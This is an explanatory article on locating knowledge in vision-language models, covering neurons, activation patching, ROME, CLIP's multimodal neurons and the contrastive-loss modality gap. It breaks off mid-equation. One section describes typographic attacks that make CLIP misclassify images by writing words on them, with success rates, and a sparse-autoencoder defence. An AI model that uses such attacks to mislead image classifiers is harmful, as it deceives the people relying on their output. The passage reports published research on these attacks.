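# Neurons and the location of knowledge in vision-language models, with cases on caption alignment and object hallucination

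## How vision-language models work and what it means to locate knowledge in them

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text and either scores how well they match or writes text about the image. These models caption photographs, answer questions about them and search image collections. They learn what a horse looks like, or which city a famous tower stands in, by gradually adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights during training. Training leaves no record of which weights hold which piece of knowledge. Knowledge localization is the attempt to show that a given piece of knowledge depends on a small, identifiable part of the model. Researchers pursue it to understand the models and in the hope of repairing them, for instance by correcting a wrong fact or stopping a model from describing objects that are not in the picture (object hallucination).

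A vision-language model's design determines how it processes an image and its caption, such as a photograph of a brown horse in a field with the caption "a horse standing in a field".

### From a photograph to a score or a sentence

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, scores how well a caption matches an image. Its image encoder turns the image into a vector, a list of numbers, and a separate text encoder does the same for the caption. Two learned matrices then project both vectors into a shared embedding space, where they can be compared directly. CLIP scales the vectors to length 1 and takes their dot product as the score. This equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs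 from the internet so that true pairs scored higher than mismatched ones. To label a photograph of a horse, one scores it against "a photo of a horse", "a photo of a cow" and so on, and picks the caption with the highest score. CLIP cannot generate text, and any knowledge of horses it contains consists in where its encoders place images and captions.

LLaVA writes sentences. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it by joining CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, a language model that had learned from text alone. They dropped CLIP's text encoder, and instead of one vector for the whole image they took a grid of vectors, one for each small square patch. A trainable matrix W, the projector, maps each patch vector into the space that the language model uses for words:

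$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Z_v stands for the patch vectors and H_v for the resulting image tokens. Each image token takes up a position in the language model's input, as a word would. The words of the question "What animal is this?" take up further positions, and the model then predicts the answer one word at a time.

The successor model LLaVA-1.5 replaced the single matrix with a two-layer network and raised the image resolution to 336 pixels a side (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). At that resolution the encoder produces a 24 × 24 grid, or 576 image tokens (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). In the version described in *X-LLaVA* (2024), the projector turns each of the 576 vectors from 1,024 numbers into 5,120. So the horse photograph takes up far more of the input than the four-word question does, and none of its 576 tokens has to resemble the vector for the word "horse".

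The order of training matters for locating knowledge in LLaVA. Liu and colleagues first trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. They then trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. The image encoder stayed fixed throughout. Much of what LLaVA can say about horses (that they eat hay, that people ride them) therefore presumably comes from Vicuna's text training, while the ability to tell a horse from a cow by sight must draw on the encoder.

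A third design leaves the image out of the word sequence. In *Flamingo* (2022), the language model stays frozen, and new cross-attention layers between its existing blocks draw in information from the image. The largest Flamingo has one before every seventh block. Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision is similar, with 8 cross-attention layers among its 40 (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*). Because the language model in this design contains no image tokens to inspect, a method built for LLaVA needs adapting before it can run on Flamingo.

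### The feed-forward neuron

The language models here are transformers, and so are most of the encoders (some versions of CLIP use an older convolutional network for images). A transformer is a stack of blocks. For every position in the input it keeps a running sum of vectors, the residual stream, to which each block makes two additions. One comes from attention heads, which copy information from some positions to others. The other comes from the feed-forward layer, which processes each position by itself:

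$$m = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}h)$$

The vector h is the current state of the residual stream, usually after a rescaling step. W_in multiplies it to give one number for each hidden unit, and σ is a nonlinear function that, in its simplest form, sets negative numbers to zero. These hidden units are the neurons, and the number that σ returns for a neuron is its activation. W_out then turns the activations into the vector m, which joins the residual stream. The same formula, written neuron by neuron, is a weighted sum:

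$$m = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \sigma(k_j \cdot h)$$

Neuron j has input weights k_j, which determine when it fires, and output weights v_j, which determine what it adds to the stream. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) called the input weights keys and the output weights values, by analogy with a lookup table. They tested the analogy on a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every neuron. A neuron in layer 13 responded to text ending in a time range, and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

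Their findings count against the idea of one neuron per concept. The annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. A layer's output also usually combines the contributions of several neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring word was not the top-scoring word of any single neuron in it.

At the end of the network, the unembedding matrix gives every word w in the vocabulary a score, or logit, which is the dot product of the final vector with that word's vector e_w. Since the residual stream is a sum, each neuron directly contributes a_j (e_w · v_j) to the logit, where a_j is the neuron's activation and v_j is its output vector. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) worked out this decomposition in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*.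 Suppose a neuron adds 0.5 to the logit of "horse" per unit of activation, and a photograph drives its activation to 3, so that it adds 1.5. A word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, so the odds of "horse" against a word the neuron doesn't affect rise by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. But if the neuron also adds 0.4 per unit to "cow", the odds of "horse" against "cow" rise by a factor of only e^0.3, or about 1.35. "Farm animal" then describes the neuron better than "horse", and seeing this requires comparing its effects on several words.

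The calculation covers only the direct path. Later layers also process the neuron's output and may amplify or cancel it, and models usually rescale the residual stream before the unembedding.

Many current models use a gated variant of the layer, in which the activation is the product of two separate functions of h. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the key-value reading to this variant too. Unlike in the ungated layer, activations can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, note that some authors use "neuron" to mean the hidden activation, as here, while others mean a dimension of a layer's output vector, so neuron counts from different papers may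 not be comparable.

### Reading, removing and restoring

The logit lens takes the residual stream at one position after a chosen layer, rescales it as the model would at the end, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix and lists the highest-scoring words. Applied after each layer at the last position of "What animal is this?", it might show filler words at first, then "animal", then "horse". The method assumes that the middle of the network uses the same embedding space as the end. Geva and colleagues called this assumption naive in their 2020 study, and their results for the early layers support that judgement. In layers 1 to 10, the word that a neuron's output weights favoured almost never matched the word that followed the text that activated the neuron most strongly. Finding no meaningful word in an early layer is therefore only weak evidence that the information is absent there.

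Ablation means overwriting a component's activation and measuring how the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists zero, the mean, random values and values from another input as possible replacements, and the choice affects the result. Setting the neuron in the example to zero removes its whole direct contribution of 1.5. If its average activation over many photographs is 1, setting it to that average removes only 1.0, the part specific to this picture. Zero may also be a value the component seldom takes in normal use, in which case some of the damage comes from giving later layers unusual input.

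Activation patching restores a component in a damaged run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation among its other names. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model sees the horse photograph and the question. The logit of "horse" exceeds that of "cow" by 4.0. The experimenter saves all the activations.
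2. In the corrupted run, random noise added to the image tokens hides the horse. The difference falls to 0.5.
3. In the patched run, the noise stays, but the experimenter overwrites one component, say the output of the feed-forward layer in block 12, with its saved value from the clean run. The difference comes back up to 1.9.

The corruption cost 3.5 and the patch returned 1.4 of it, so the component recovered 40% of the effect:

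$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{1.9 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = 0.4$$

Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a map of the network. Liu, Zhong and colleagues corrupt the input by adding noise to all the image tokens, at three times the tokens' standard deviation, which reduces the models they study to chance accuracy. Another method is to replace the input with a different one. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, pairs "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in" and checks whether an activation from the first prompt shifts the second answer from Rome towards Paris.

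A patch that brings the answer back shows that the restored activation was sufficient, given everything else in the damaged run, but not that it was necessary. A patch that changes nothing does not show that the relevant information was elsewhere, although *PatchLens* interprets it that way. Suppose the answer is a cubic polynomial in x and y, the activations of two components, each measured from its corrupted value. Restoring x alone leaves y at zero, so three of the polynomial's ten terms (xy, x²y and xy²) stay at zero as well. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) derives such blind spots exactly for idealised networks. When the connections between components are affine (linear plus a constant), patching one site at a time misses 30.0% of the dimensions of the cubic class with two sites and 71.4% with five.

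### Four claims that papers run together

The sentence "this part of the model knows about horses" can mean at least four things:

1. A neuron's activation correlates with the presence of horses.
2. One can read "horse" from the vectors at a certain layer.
3. The model needs a certain component in order to output "horse".
4. The weights of that component store what the model knows about horses.

To show that a neuron's activation correlates with horses, researchers need to record it over a broad sample of images, including cows, saddles and empty fields. The images that activate the neuron most may all show horses, but other things could activate it only a little less.

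Reading "horse" from a layer takes a logit lens or a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's frozen vectors. A probe's baseline deserves more attention than it usually gets. Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict properties of a text from the feed-forward activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and reached an accuracy of 0.827. Probes on a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing, reached 0.798. Random layers still pass their input along in scrambled form, and a probe can recover much of it. Finding information at a layer therefore doesn't show that training put it there or that the model uses it.

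Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for an output. Removing the component should impair the output "horse" much more than other outputs, and removing the same number of random components should have little effect. A negative result is ambiguous here too, because a second component may carry the same information and compensate for the missing one.

Storage is the strongest of the four claims, and a component can be needed to answer a question without storing the answer. In LLaVA, for example, the language model receives nothing from the photograph without the projector, so it cannot answer any question about what the photograph shows. That is no reason to think the projector stores the fact that horses eat hay, since it carries information that other parts hold or use. To show that a component stores a fact, researchers need to change its weights and check that the model's answers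 about that fact change, under new wordings of the question and in new photographs, while neighbouring facts stay the same. They also need to try the same change in other places, because the location means little if the change works equally well anywhere.

### Knowledge neurons and ROME

Researchers first looked for stored facts in text-only models, and studies of vision-language models adopted most of their methods. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". To find the neurons that contribute to the answer "Dublin", they raised each neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps, and at each step measured how sensitive the probability of the correct answer was to that activation. The sum of these sensitivities, multiplied by the neuron's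 actual activation, gives its attribution score. They kept the high-scoring neurons that recurred across different wordings of the same fact.

Dai and colleagues identified an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact in BERT, out of nearly 37,000 in the model. That average partly reflects their method, since they adjusted their threshold until it fell between 2 and 5, so it says little on its own about how compactly BERT stores facts. The interventions are better evidence. Setting the neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen by activation alone lowered it by only 1.5%, which shows that a neuron can be highly active and have little effect on the answer. Still, the correct answer kept most of its probability when the knowledge neurons were zeroed, so the model clearly had other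 ways to produce it.

Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from these neurons' output weights and adding a multiple of the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), a critique, calls it an ambitious step to go from neurons that respond to shallow textual patterns to neurons that store knowledge, and a success rate of about a third is not enough to justify that step.

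In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied layers rather than neurons. They ran activation patching on GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle". Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only feed-forward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. They inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

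Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), was meant to test where facts are stored. It treats the matrix W_out of one middle layer as a memory that maps a key vector, computed from the subject, to a value vector, computed from the desired answer. A small change to the matrix makes the key for "Space Needle" return a value that leads the model to output "Paris", while changing the values for other keys as little as possible. The key is a pattern over the whole layer, so ROME does not test whether individual neurons store facts. On a standard set of facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, however, so producing the new answer does not by itself show that the edit was made where the fact is stored.

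In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared edits at different layers of the language model GPT-J. For 652 facts that the model gets right, they measured how much of the answer patching restored at each layer and how well ROME worked there. If patching finds where a fact is stored, ROME should work better at layers where patching restores more of the answer. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the two measures were slightly negatively correlated (−0.13), and at most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the patching results raised that to 94.8%. At every layer they tried except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the possible gain in the new answer's probability.

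So an edit can override a fact at a layer where patching finds little trace of it, and a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues still consider patching a reasonable way to see where information about a fact appears while the model runs, but their result shows that we can't infer from this where the weights store the fact.

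## Neurons in CLIP that respond to both a picture and a word

The work on knowledge neurons and ROME started from a fact and looked for the place in the network that produces it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) instead started from neurons in CLIP's image encoder and studied what each one responds to. Some responded to the same person or subject in photographs, drawings and pictures of the written name, and they called these multimodal neurons.

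"Text" here means text inside an image. CLIP's image encoder receives only pixels, so a neuron that responds to the word "spider" is responding to a picture of six letters, and CLIP's separate text encoder plays no part in that response. Training pushes the two encoders to produce similar outputs for an image and its caption, so similarity between them is expected. It is less obvious that the image encoder alone should learn to treat a picture of a word like a picture of the thing it names.

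### The Spider-Man neuron

The main model in the study was CLIP RN50x4, whose image encoder is an enlarged version of the convolutional network ResNet-50. A neuron in such a network is a detector that the network applies at every location in the image, so it has a grid of activations instead of a single one. Goh and colleagues concentrated on the last convolutional layer. Only an attention layer follows it, which pools the grid into a single vector that CLIP compares with captions.

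They relied on two tools. The first, feature visualization, adjusts an input's pixels step by step to maximize the neuron's activation, producing a synthetic picture of what the neuron responds to most strongly. The second runs a large image collection through the model and keeps the images that activate the neuron most. They also rendered English words as images and listed the words with the highest activations.

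Neuron 244 in CLIP responds to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him and to the written word "spider". For comparison, Goh and colleagues showed a person detector from Inception v1, an older image classifier, that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. Other CLIP neurons respond to regions of the world, emotions, holidays, brands or art styles. A "positivity" neuron responds to images of the words "thank you", "merci", "danke" and "gracias", which look different from one another, so the shapes of the letters can't explain its behaviour. However, the researchers found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning.

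In a sample of 50 neurons from the layer, they themselves judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% to have several meanings and 6% to be uninterpretable so far. The 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is 64% to 88%.

Top images alone can mislead, so the researchers looked at the whole range of activations for a few neurons. They gathered about 650 images that activated a "Donald Trump" neuron to different degrees, and a labeller sorted them without seeing the activations. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. Photographs of close associates such as Mike Pence activated the neuron more weakly. The same procedure showed that the top images gave the wrong impression of an "East Africa" neuron. Its strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, but at medium strength, which is much more common, it responded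 mostly to the ethnicity of the people in the picture.

### The comparison with neurons in the human brain

Goh and colleagues presented the CLIP neurons as counterparts of cells that neuroscientists had found in people. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. One neuron in the hippocampus fired at photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the letters of her name. It did not fire at other images of Catwoman.

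Such cells were rare in the recordings. Of 993 units (many of which combined the signals of several cells), 132 responded to at least one picture, 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing, and only 8 responded to both pictures of a person and that person's written name. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) found a higher share in a larger data set, reported in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*. Of 314 units that each responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, 86 also responded to the written name.

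These CLIP neurons resemble the human ones in two ways. A single unit responds to stimuli that share a subject but look almost nothing alike, and it also responds to related subjects. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, a well-known "Jennifer Aniston" neuron also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, much as CLIP's Trump neuron responds to Pence.

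But there is much less evidence about the human cells. A patient in the 2005 study saw about 90 images in a half-hour session, whereas researchers can run millions through CLIP. Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied that they had found cells devoted to one person. They argued that if half an hour is enough to find a picture that excites a cell, the cell probably also responds to things the patient wasn't shown.

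Human concept cells and CLIP neurons also do different jobs. Some human cells respond to spoken names, whereas CLIP cannot process sound. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes one such cell that responded to the name of the television host Oprah Winfrey. Niediek and colleagues found that concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active while patients recalled a story, before the relevant picture appeared, whereas a CLIP neuron responds only to its current input image. People who lose parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures, while CLIP's neurons lie directly on the path from the picture to the classification.

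### Written words that change the classification

If the same neuron responds to an object and to its name, writing the name on a picture of something else might make CLIP classify the picture as that object. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. Neuron 1330, for example, responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". In its announcement of the study, OpenAI showed that writing "$$$" over a photograph of a dog could make the model classify the dog as a piggy bank.

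To measure how often this works, the researchers placed text at the same eight positions on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. A linear probe on CLIP's image vectors classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly without the text. An attack counted as a success if it changed the top class to the intended one.

| Text on the image | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
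|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Handwritten labels on real objects often fooled the model too.

These figures show that written words influence CLIP's output, but they are weaker evidence about particular neurons. The researchers found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by inspecting neurons, but they found "shark" by trying out short class names, and it worked more often than two of the three words that came from neurons. They also don't report switching off neuron 1330 and repeating the "$$$" attack, so other neurons that respond to the same string may cause much of the effect.

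They did intervene directly on neurons for emotions. For a series of words such as "surprised", they used the model's weights to work out which image neurons should raise the word's score. They then showed CLIP a blank image, artificially increased the top neuron's activation and confirmed that the word's score rose. This shows that the neuron causally affects the score, at least when its activation alone is raised on a blank image. It doesn't show whether the model needs the neuron to recognise the emotion in a photograph.

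### The missing San Francisco neuron

Researchers have not found a neuron for everything CLIP can do. OpenAI's researchers noticed that the model could often recognise their own photographs of San Francisco, and sometimes even identify the neighbourhood. They searched for a San Francisco neuron but found none, and they could not break the concept down into neurons with simpler meanings, such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the model encoded San Francisco "either as a direction or as some other more complex manifold".

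A direction here is a fixed set of weights over many neurons. The weighted sum of their activations can be high for San Francisco and low for everywhere else, even though each neuron responds to many places. If the city were instead represented on a more complex manifold, its activation patterns would lie along a curved shape that no single set of weights could isolate. Examining neurons one at a time would not reveal the city in either case, so failing to find a neuron for it does not show that the model lacks the knowledge.

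Many concepts fall between these extremes. Most of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, and the model represents them by combinations of neurons. Emotions combine in ways that are easier to follow: "bored" comes out as a relaxed neuron plus a grumpy one, and "surprised" as celebration plus shock. (Goh and colleagues tidied these sums by hand, removing neurons that respond to pairs of letters.)

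Conversely, one neuron can respond to several concepts, in which case it is called polysemantic. One neuron in CLIP responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. The first three share a string of letters, and Goh and colleagues wondered whether the model had once confused the written words and then kept the concepts together. They also considered that sharing neurons might let the model represent more concepts, and they did not rule out coincidence. Even the Spider-Man neuron is a borderline case, since a spider and a man in a red suit have little in common apart from the word "spider".

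Neurons with several meanings are a practical problem for anyone trying to locate knowledge. A researcher cannot tell from a high activation of the Philadelphia neuron which of its subjects is in the picture, and removing the neuron to erase the model's knowledge of the city could also damage its knowledge of the Philippines.

### Following a neuron's effect through later attention layers

Top images show what activates a neuron, but not what the neuron contributes to CLIP's output. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied that contribution in the transformer version of the model in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. Most of their experiments used the 12-layer ViT-B-32. In the transformer version, an extra position, the class token, passes through the network with the image patches. A matrix P projects the class token's final vector into the shared embedding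 space to give the image embedding.

Multiplying the neuron's output weights by P, as the logit lens would, captures only the neuron's direct effect, which is what it adds at the class token. What the neuron adds at an image patch, such as one showing a horse's head, can reach the class token only through a later attention head. Earlier work had also found that the direct contributions of CLIP's feed-forward layers are nearly the same for every image, so they do little to distinguish a horse from a cow.

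Ablating the neuron captures every route, but other neurons and later layers partly compensate for the loss.

Gandelsman and colleagues therefore computed the part of the effect that travels through later attention heads and from there straight to the output. They called it the second-order effect:

$$\phi_n(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\ \sum_{h}\ \sum_{i}\ p_i(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\,\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w_n\big)$$

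Here n is a neuron in layer l, and p_i is its activation at token i of image I. The number a_i is the share of attention that the class token pays to token i in head h of a later layer l'. The vector w_n holds the neuron's output weights, and W_VO is the matrix that the head applies to whatever it copies. (The formula leaves out the model's rescaling steps, which the actual computation includes.)

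Suppose the neuron has an activation of 3 on one patch and a later head gives that patch 20% of its attention. The neuron then adds 0.6 times a fixed vector to the image embedding. Another head that gives the patch 5% adds 0.15 times a different fixed vector. The second-order effect is the sum of all such terms.

The largest effects came from layers 8 to 10, and each neuron mattered for fewer than 2% of images. When the researchers replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 with their averages, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6%. When they replaced the activations themselves and let the rest of the network respond, it fell only to 52.3%. The gap measures how much later layers compensate. The 29.6% figure does not show how a working model would perform without these neurons, because that calculation subtracts their contribution at the end, when later layers can no longer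 compensate.

### Writing a neuron as a sum of words

A neuron can push the embedding in a different direction for each image, because different heads apply different matrices. Gandelsman and colleagues found that classification accuracy still hardly dropped when they replaced each neuron's effect with a multiple of a single vector r_n, plus a constant. In layer 9, however, the best single direction accounted for 48.2% of the variance in the second-order effects, so the approximation is not a complete description.

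Since r_n lies in the shared embedding space, a weighted sum of text vectors can approximate it:

$$r_n \approx \sum_{j} \gamma_j\,t_j$$

Each t_j is the text encoder's vector for one word from a list of the 30,000 most common in English, and all but a few of the weights γ_j are zero. An algorithm picks the word that best matches r_n, then the word that best matches what remains, and so on, refitting the weights as it goes. For one neuron in layer 9, four of the leading words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". For another, they were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it had the largest effect showed both cars and boats. Neurons with several meanings were common in this version of CLIP too.

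The model needed 128 words per neuron to come close to its original accuracy. The top few words therefore give only a hint of what a neuron does, and the many remaining words on the list account for much of its effect.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether the word lists could predict CLIP's mistakes. To make CLIP confuse dogs with deer, they selected the 100 neurons that most affected that choice and collected the words that these neurons linked to deer. A language model wrote scenes combining a dog with these words, and an image generator drew them. CLIP classified an average of 22.7 out of 100 pictures as deer, compared with 0.3 for words from random neurons and 3.3 for words whose text vectors lay closest to the difference between the two classes. The effect was smaller for other pairs. For ships and trucks, the method caused 5.7 errors per 100 pictures and the alternatives caused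 none. For birds and frogs, it caused 8.0, against 5.0 for words chosen by text-vector similarity, a difference well within the variation between repeats. The word lists contain information about CLIP's mistakes, although most of the pictures did not cause the intended error.

They also used the neurons to outline objects, by averaging the activation maps of the 200 neurons most closely aligned with a class name and marking the patches above a threshold. This labelled 78.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 76.5% for an earlier method based on attention heads.

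The formula treats the attention shares as fixed. The analysis doesn't cover how a neuron can change where a later head attends, or how neurons can cancel one another.

### Units smaller than a neuron, and units that are not neurons

The finding that each neuron has one direction does not hold for the convolutional version of CLIP, where the Spider-Man neuron appeared. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, studied a larger model of that family, RN50x16. Reducing each neuron in the last convolutional layer to one direction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, and using four directions still gave only 70.0%.

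They then split each neuron's contribution according to the attention head that carries it to the output. For these neuron-head pairs, one direction was enough to keep the full 70.7%. A butterfly neuron, paired with one head, had its largest effect on pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. A neuron's contribution thus depends partly on the head that carries it, and a label such as "butterfly" averages over several more specific roles. Many of the pairs still had several meanings.

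Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, looked for better units than the model's own neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite activations as a few active units, called SAE features. By forcing SAE features to high values one at a time, they could steer CLIP towards about 550 of 5,000 words, compared with about 50 when they steered neurons. But they tested far more features than neurons. They use "neurons" to mean the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, whereas there were 49,152 features. They tested a quarter of each, or 192 neurons and some 12,000 features, so the neurons reached more words per unit tested.

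They also tested a defence against typographic attacks by setting to zero 495 features that were more active when an image had a misleading word on it. Accuracy on three collections of such images rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 percentage points. Something in those features clearly contributes to the errors. But an existing defence that leaves the image encoder unchanged and only inserts a learned token before the class name in the caption reached 73%, 66% and 83% on the same collections. As with ROME, fixing a behaviour at one place in the model is poor evidence that it originates there.

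## How CLIP matches images with captions, and the gap between the two in its embedding space

The neurons in CLIP's image encoder can affect a caption's score only through the one vector the encoder outputs. The meaning of a similarity of, say, 0.3 between this vector and the caption's vector depends on CLIP's training objective, the contrastive loss.

### The contrastive loss

CLIP trains on batches of N images and their N captions. Write x_i for the vector of image i and y_i for the vector of its caption, both scaled to length 1. The loss for finding the right caption for each image is

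$$L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true caption among all the captions in the batch. A second loss does the same for matching each caption to its image, and CLIP minimizes the average of the two. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. CLIP learns τ along with its other parameters, and *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives its final value as 0.01.

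Take a batch of two, with made-up similarities:

| | "a horse in a field" | "a cow in a barn" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the horse | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Photograph of the cow | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Dividing the horse photograph's similarities by 0.01 gives 30 and 26. The right caption leads by 4, so its probability is 1/(1 + e^−4), or 98.2%, and the loss is 0.018. For the cow photograph, the lead is 5 and the loss is 0.007. In the other direction, from caption to photograph, the right photograph leads by 6 for the horse caption (loss 0.002) and by 3 for the cow caption (loss 0.049). The four losses average 0.019, which leaves little for training to improve.

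Adding 0.5 to every number in the table would leave the leads and the loss unchanged, because the contrastive loss depends only on differences between similarities. A caption therefore doesn't need to be close to its image, as long as the other captions are further away. The horse caption's cosine of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees, yet its probability is 98%. This is possible because the temperature is low. At a temperature of 1, the same lead of 0.04 would give the right caption a probability of only 51%.

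CLIPScore turns this similarity into a measure of caption quality. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) defined it in *CLIPScore* as

$$\text{CLIPScore}(x,y)=2.5\cdot\max(x\cdot y,\,0)$$

The horse caption scores 0.75. Most earlier measures compare a caption with captions that people have written for the same image, whereas CLIPScore needs only the image. The factor of 2.5 spreads the scores over a range from 0 to 1, since the cosines rarely rise above about 0.4 even for good captions, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that a caption is 75% correct. The measure is most meaningful for comparing captions of the same image.

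### The modality gap

Good captions score so low because image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space. Liang and colleagues called this separation the modality gap and defined it as the difference between the mean image vector and the mean text vector:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$$

Suppose the embedding space has three dimensions, with the horse photograph at (0.8, 0, 0.6), the cow photograph at (0, 0.8, 0.6), and their captions at (0.8, 0, −0.6) and (0, 0.8, −0.6). The first two coordinates encode the animal, and the third encodes only whether the vector came from an image or a text. The mean is (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) for the photographs and (0.4, 0.4, −0.6) for the captions, so the gap is (0, 0, 1.2), which has length 1.2. Each photograph has a similarity of 0.28 to its own caption and −0.36 to the other. Dropping the third coordinate would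 raise these to 0.64 and 0, so the similarity to the right caption would still be 0.64 higher.

Liang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.82 in CLIP for 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with five human-written captions each. They found similar gaps in models that pair text with videos or medical images. In *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) trained their own model with CLIP's loss and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.33 between COCO images and their true captions.

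### Rival explanations

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the state of the two encoders before training. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. For a randomly initialized ResNet, the average cosine between the vectors of two different images was 0.99, and the effect persisted when the inputs were pure noise. They proved that, under mild conditions, a layer with random weights followed by a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, very probably reduces the angle between two vectors. They also randomly initialized one architecture 25 times and got 25 distinct cones. CLIP has two encoders, so it starts with two cones, and on this account training never merges them.

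Shi and colleagues (2023) proposed that training fails to merge the image and text vectors because they get stuck in a local minimum, an arrangement that every small change makes worse although a better one exists elsewhere. Liang and colleagues tested something similar by moving CLIP's two sets of vectors towards each other in small steps. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) write in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* that the loss rose in this test at low temperature, but that this barrier disappeared at higher temperatures or without wrongly matched pairs. The test moved all the vectors along one line, however, and training could take other routes.

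A third account blames the part of the loss that pushes images away from captions. For one image, the loss splits into two terms:

$$-\frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\tau}+\log\sum_j\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)$$

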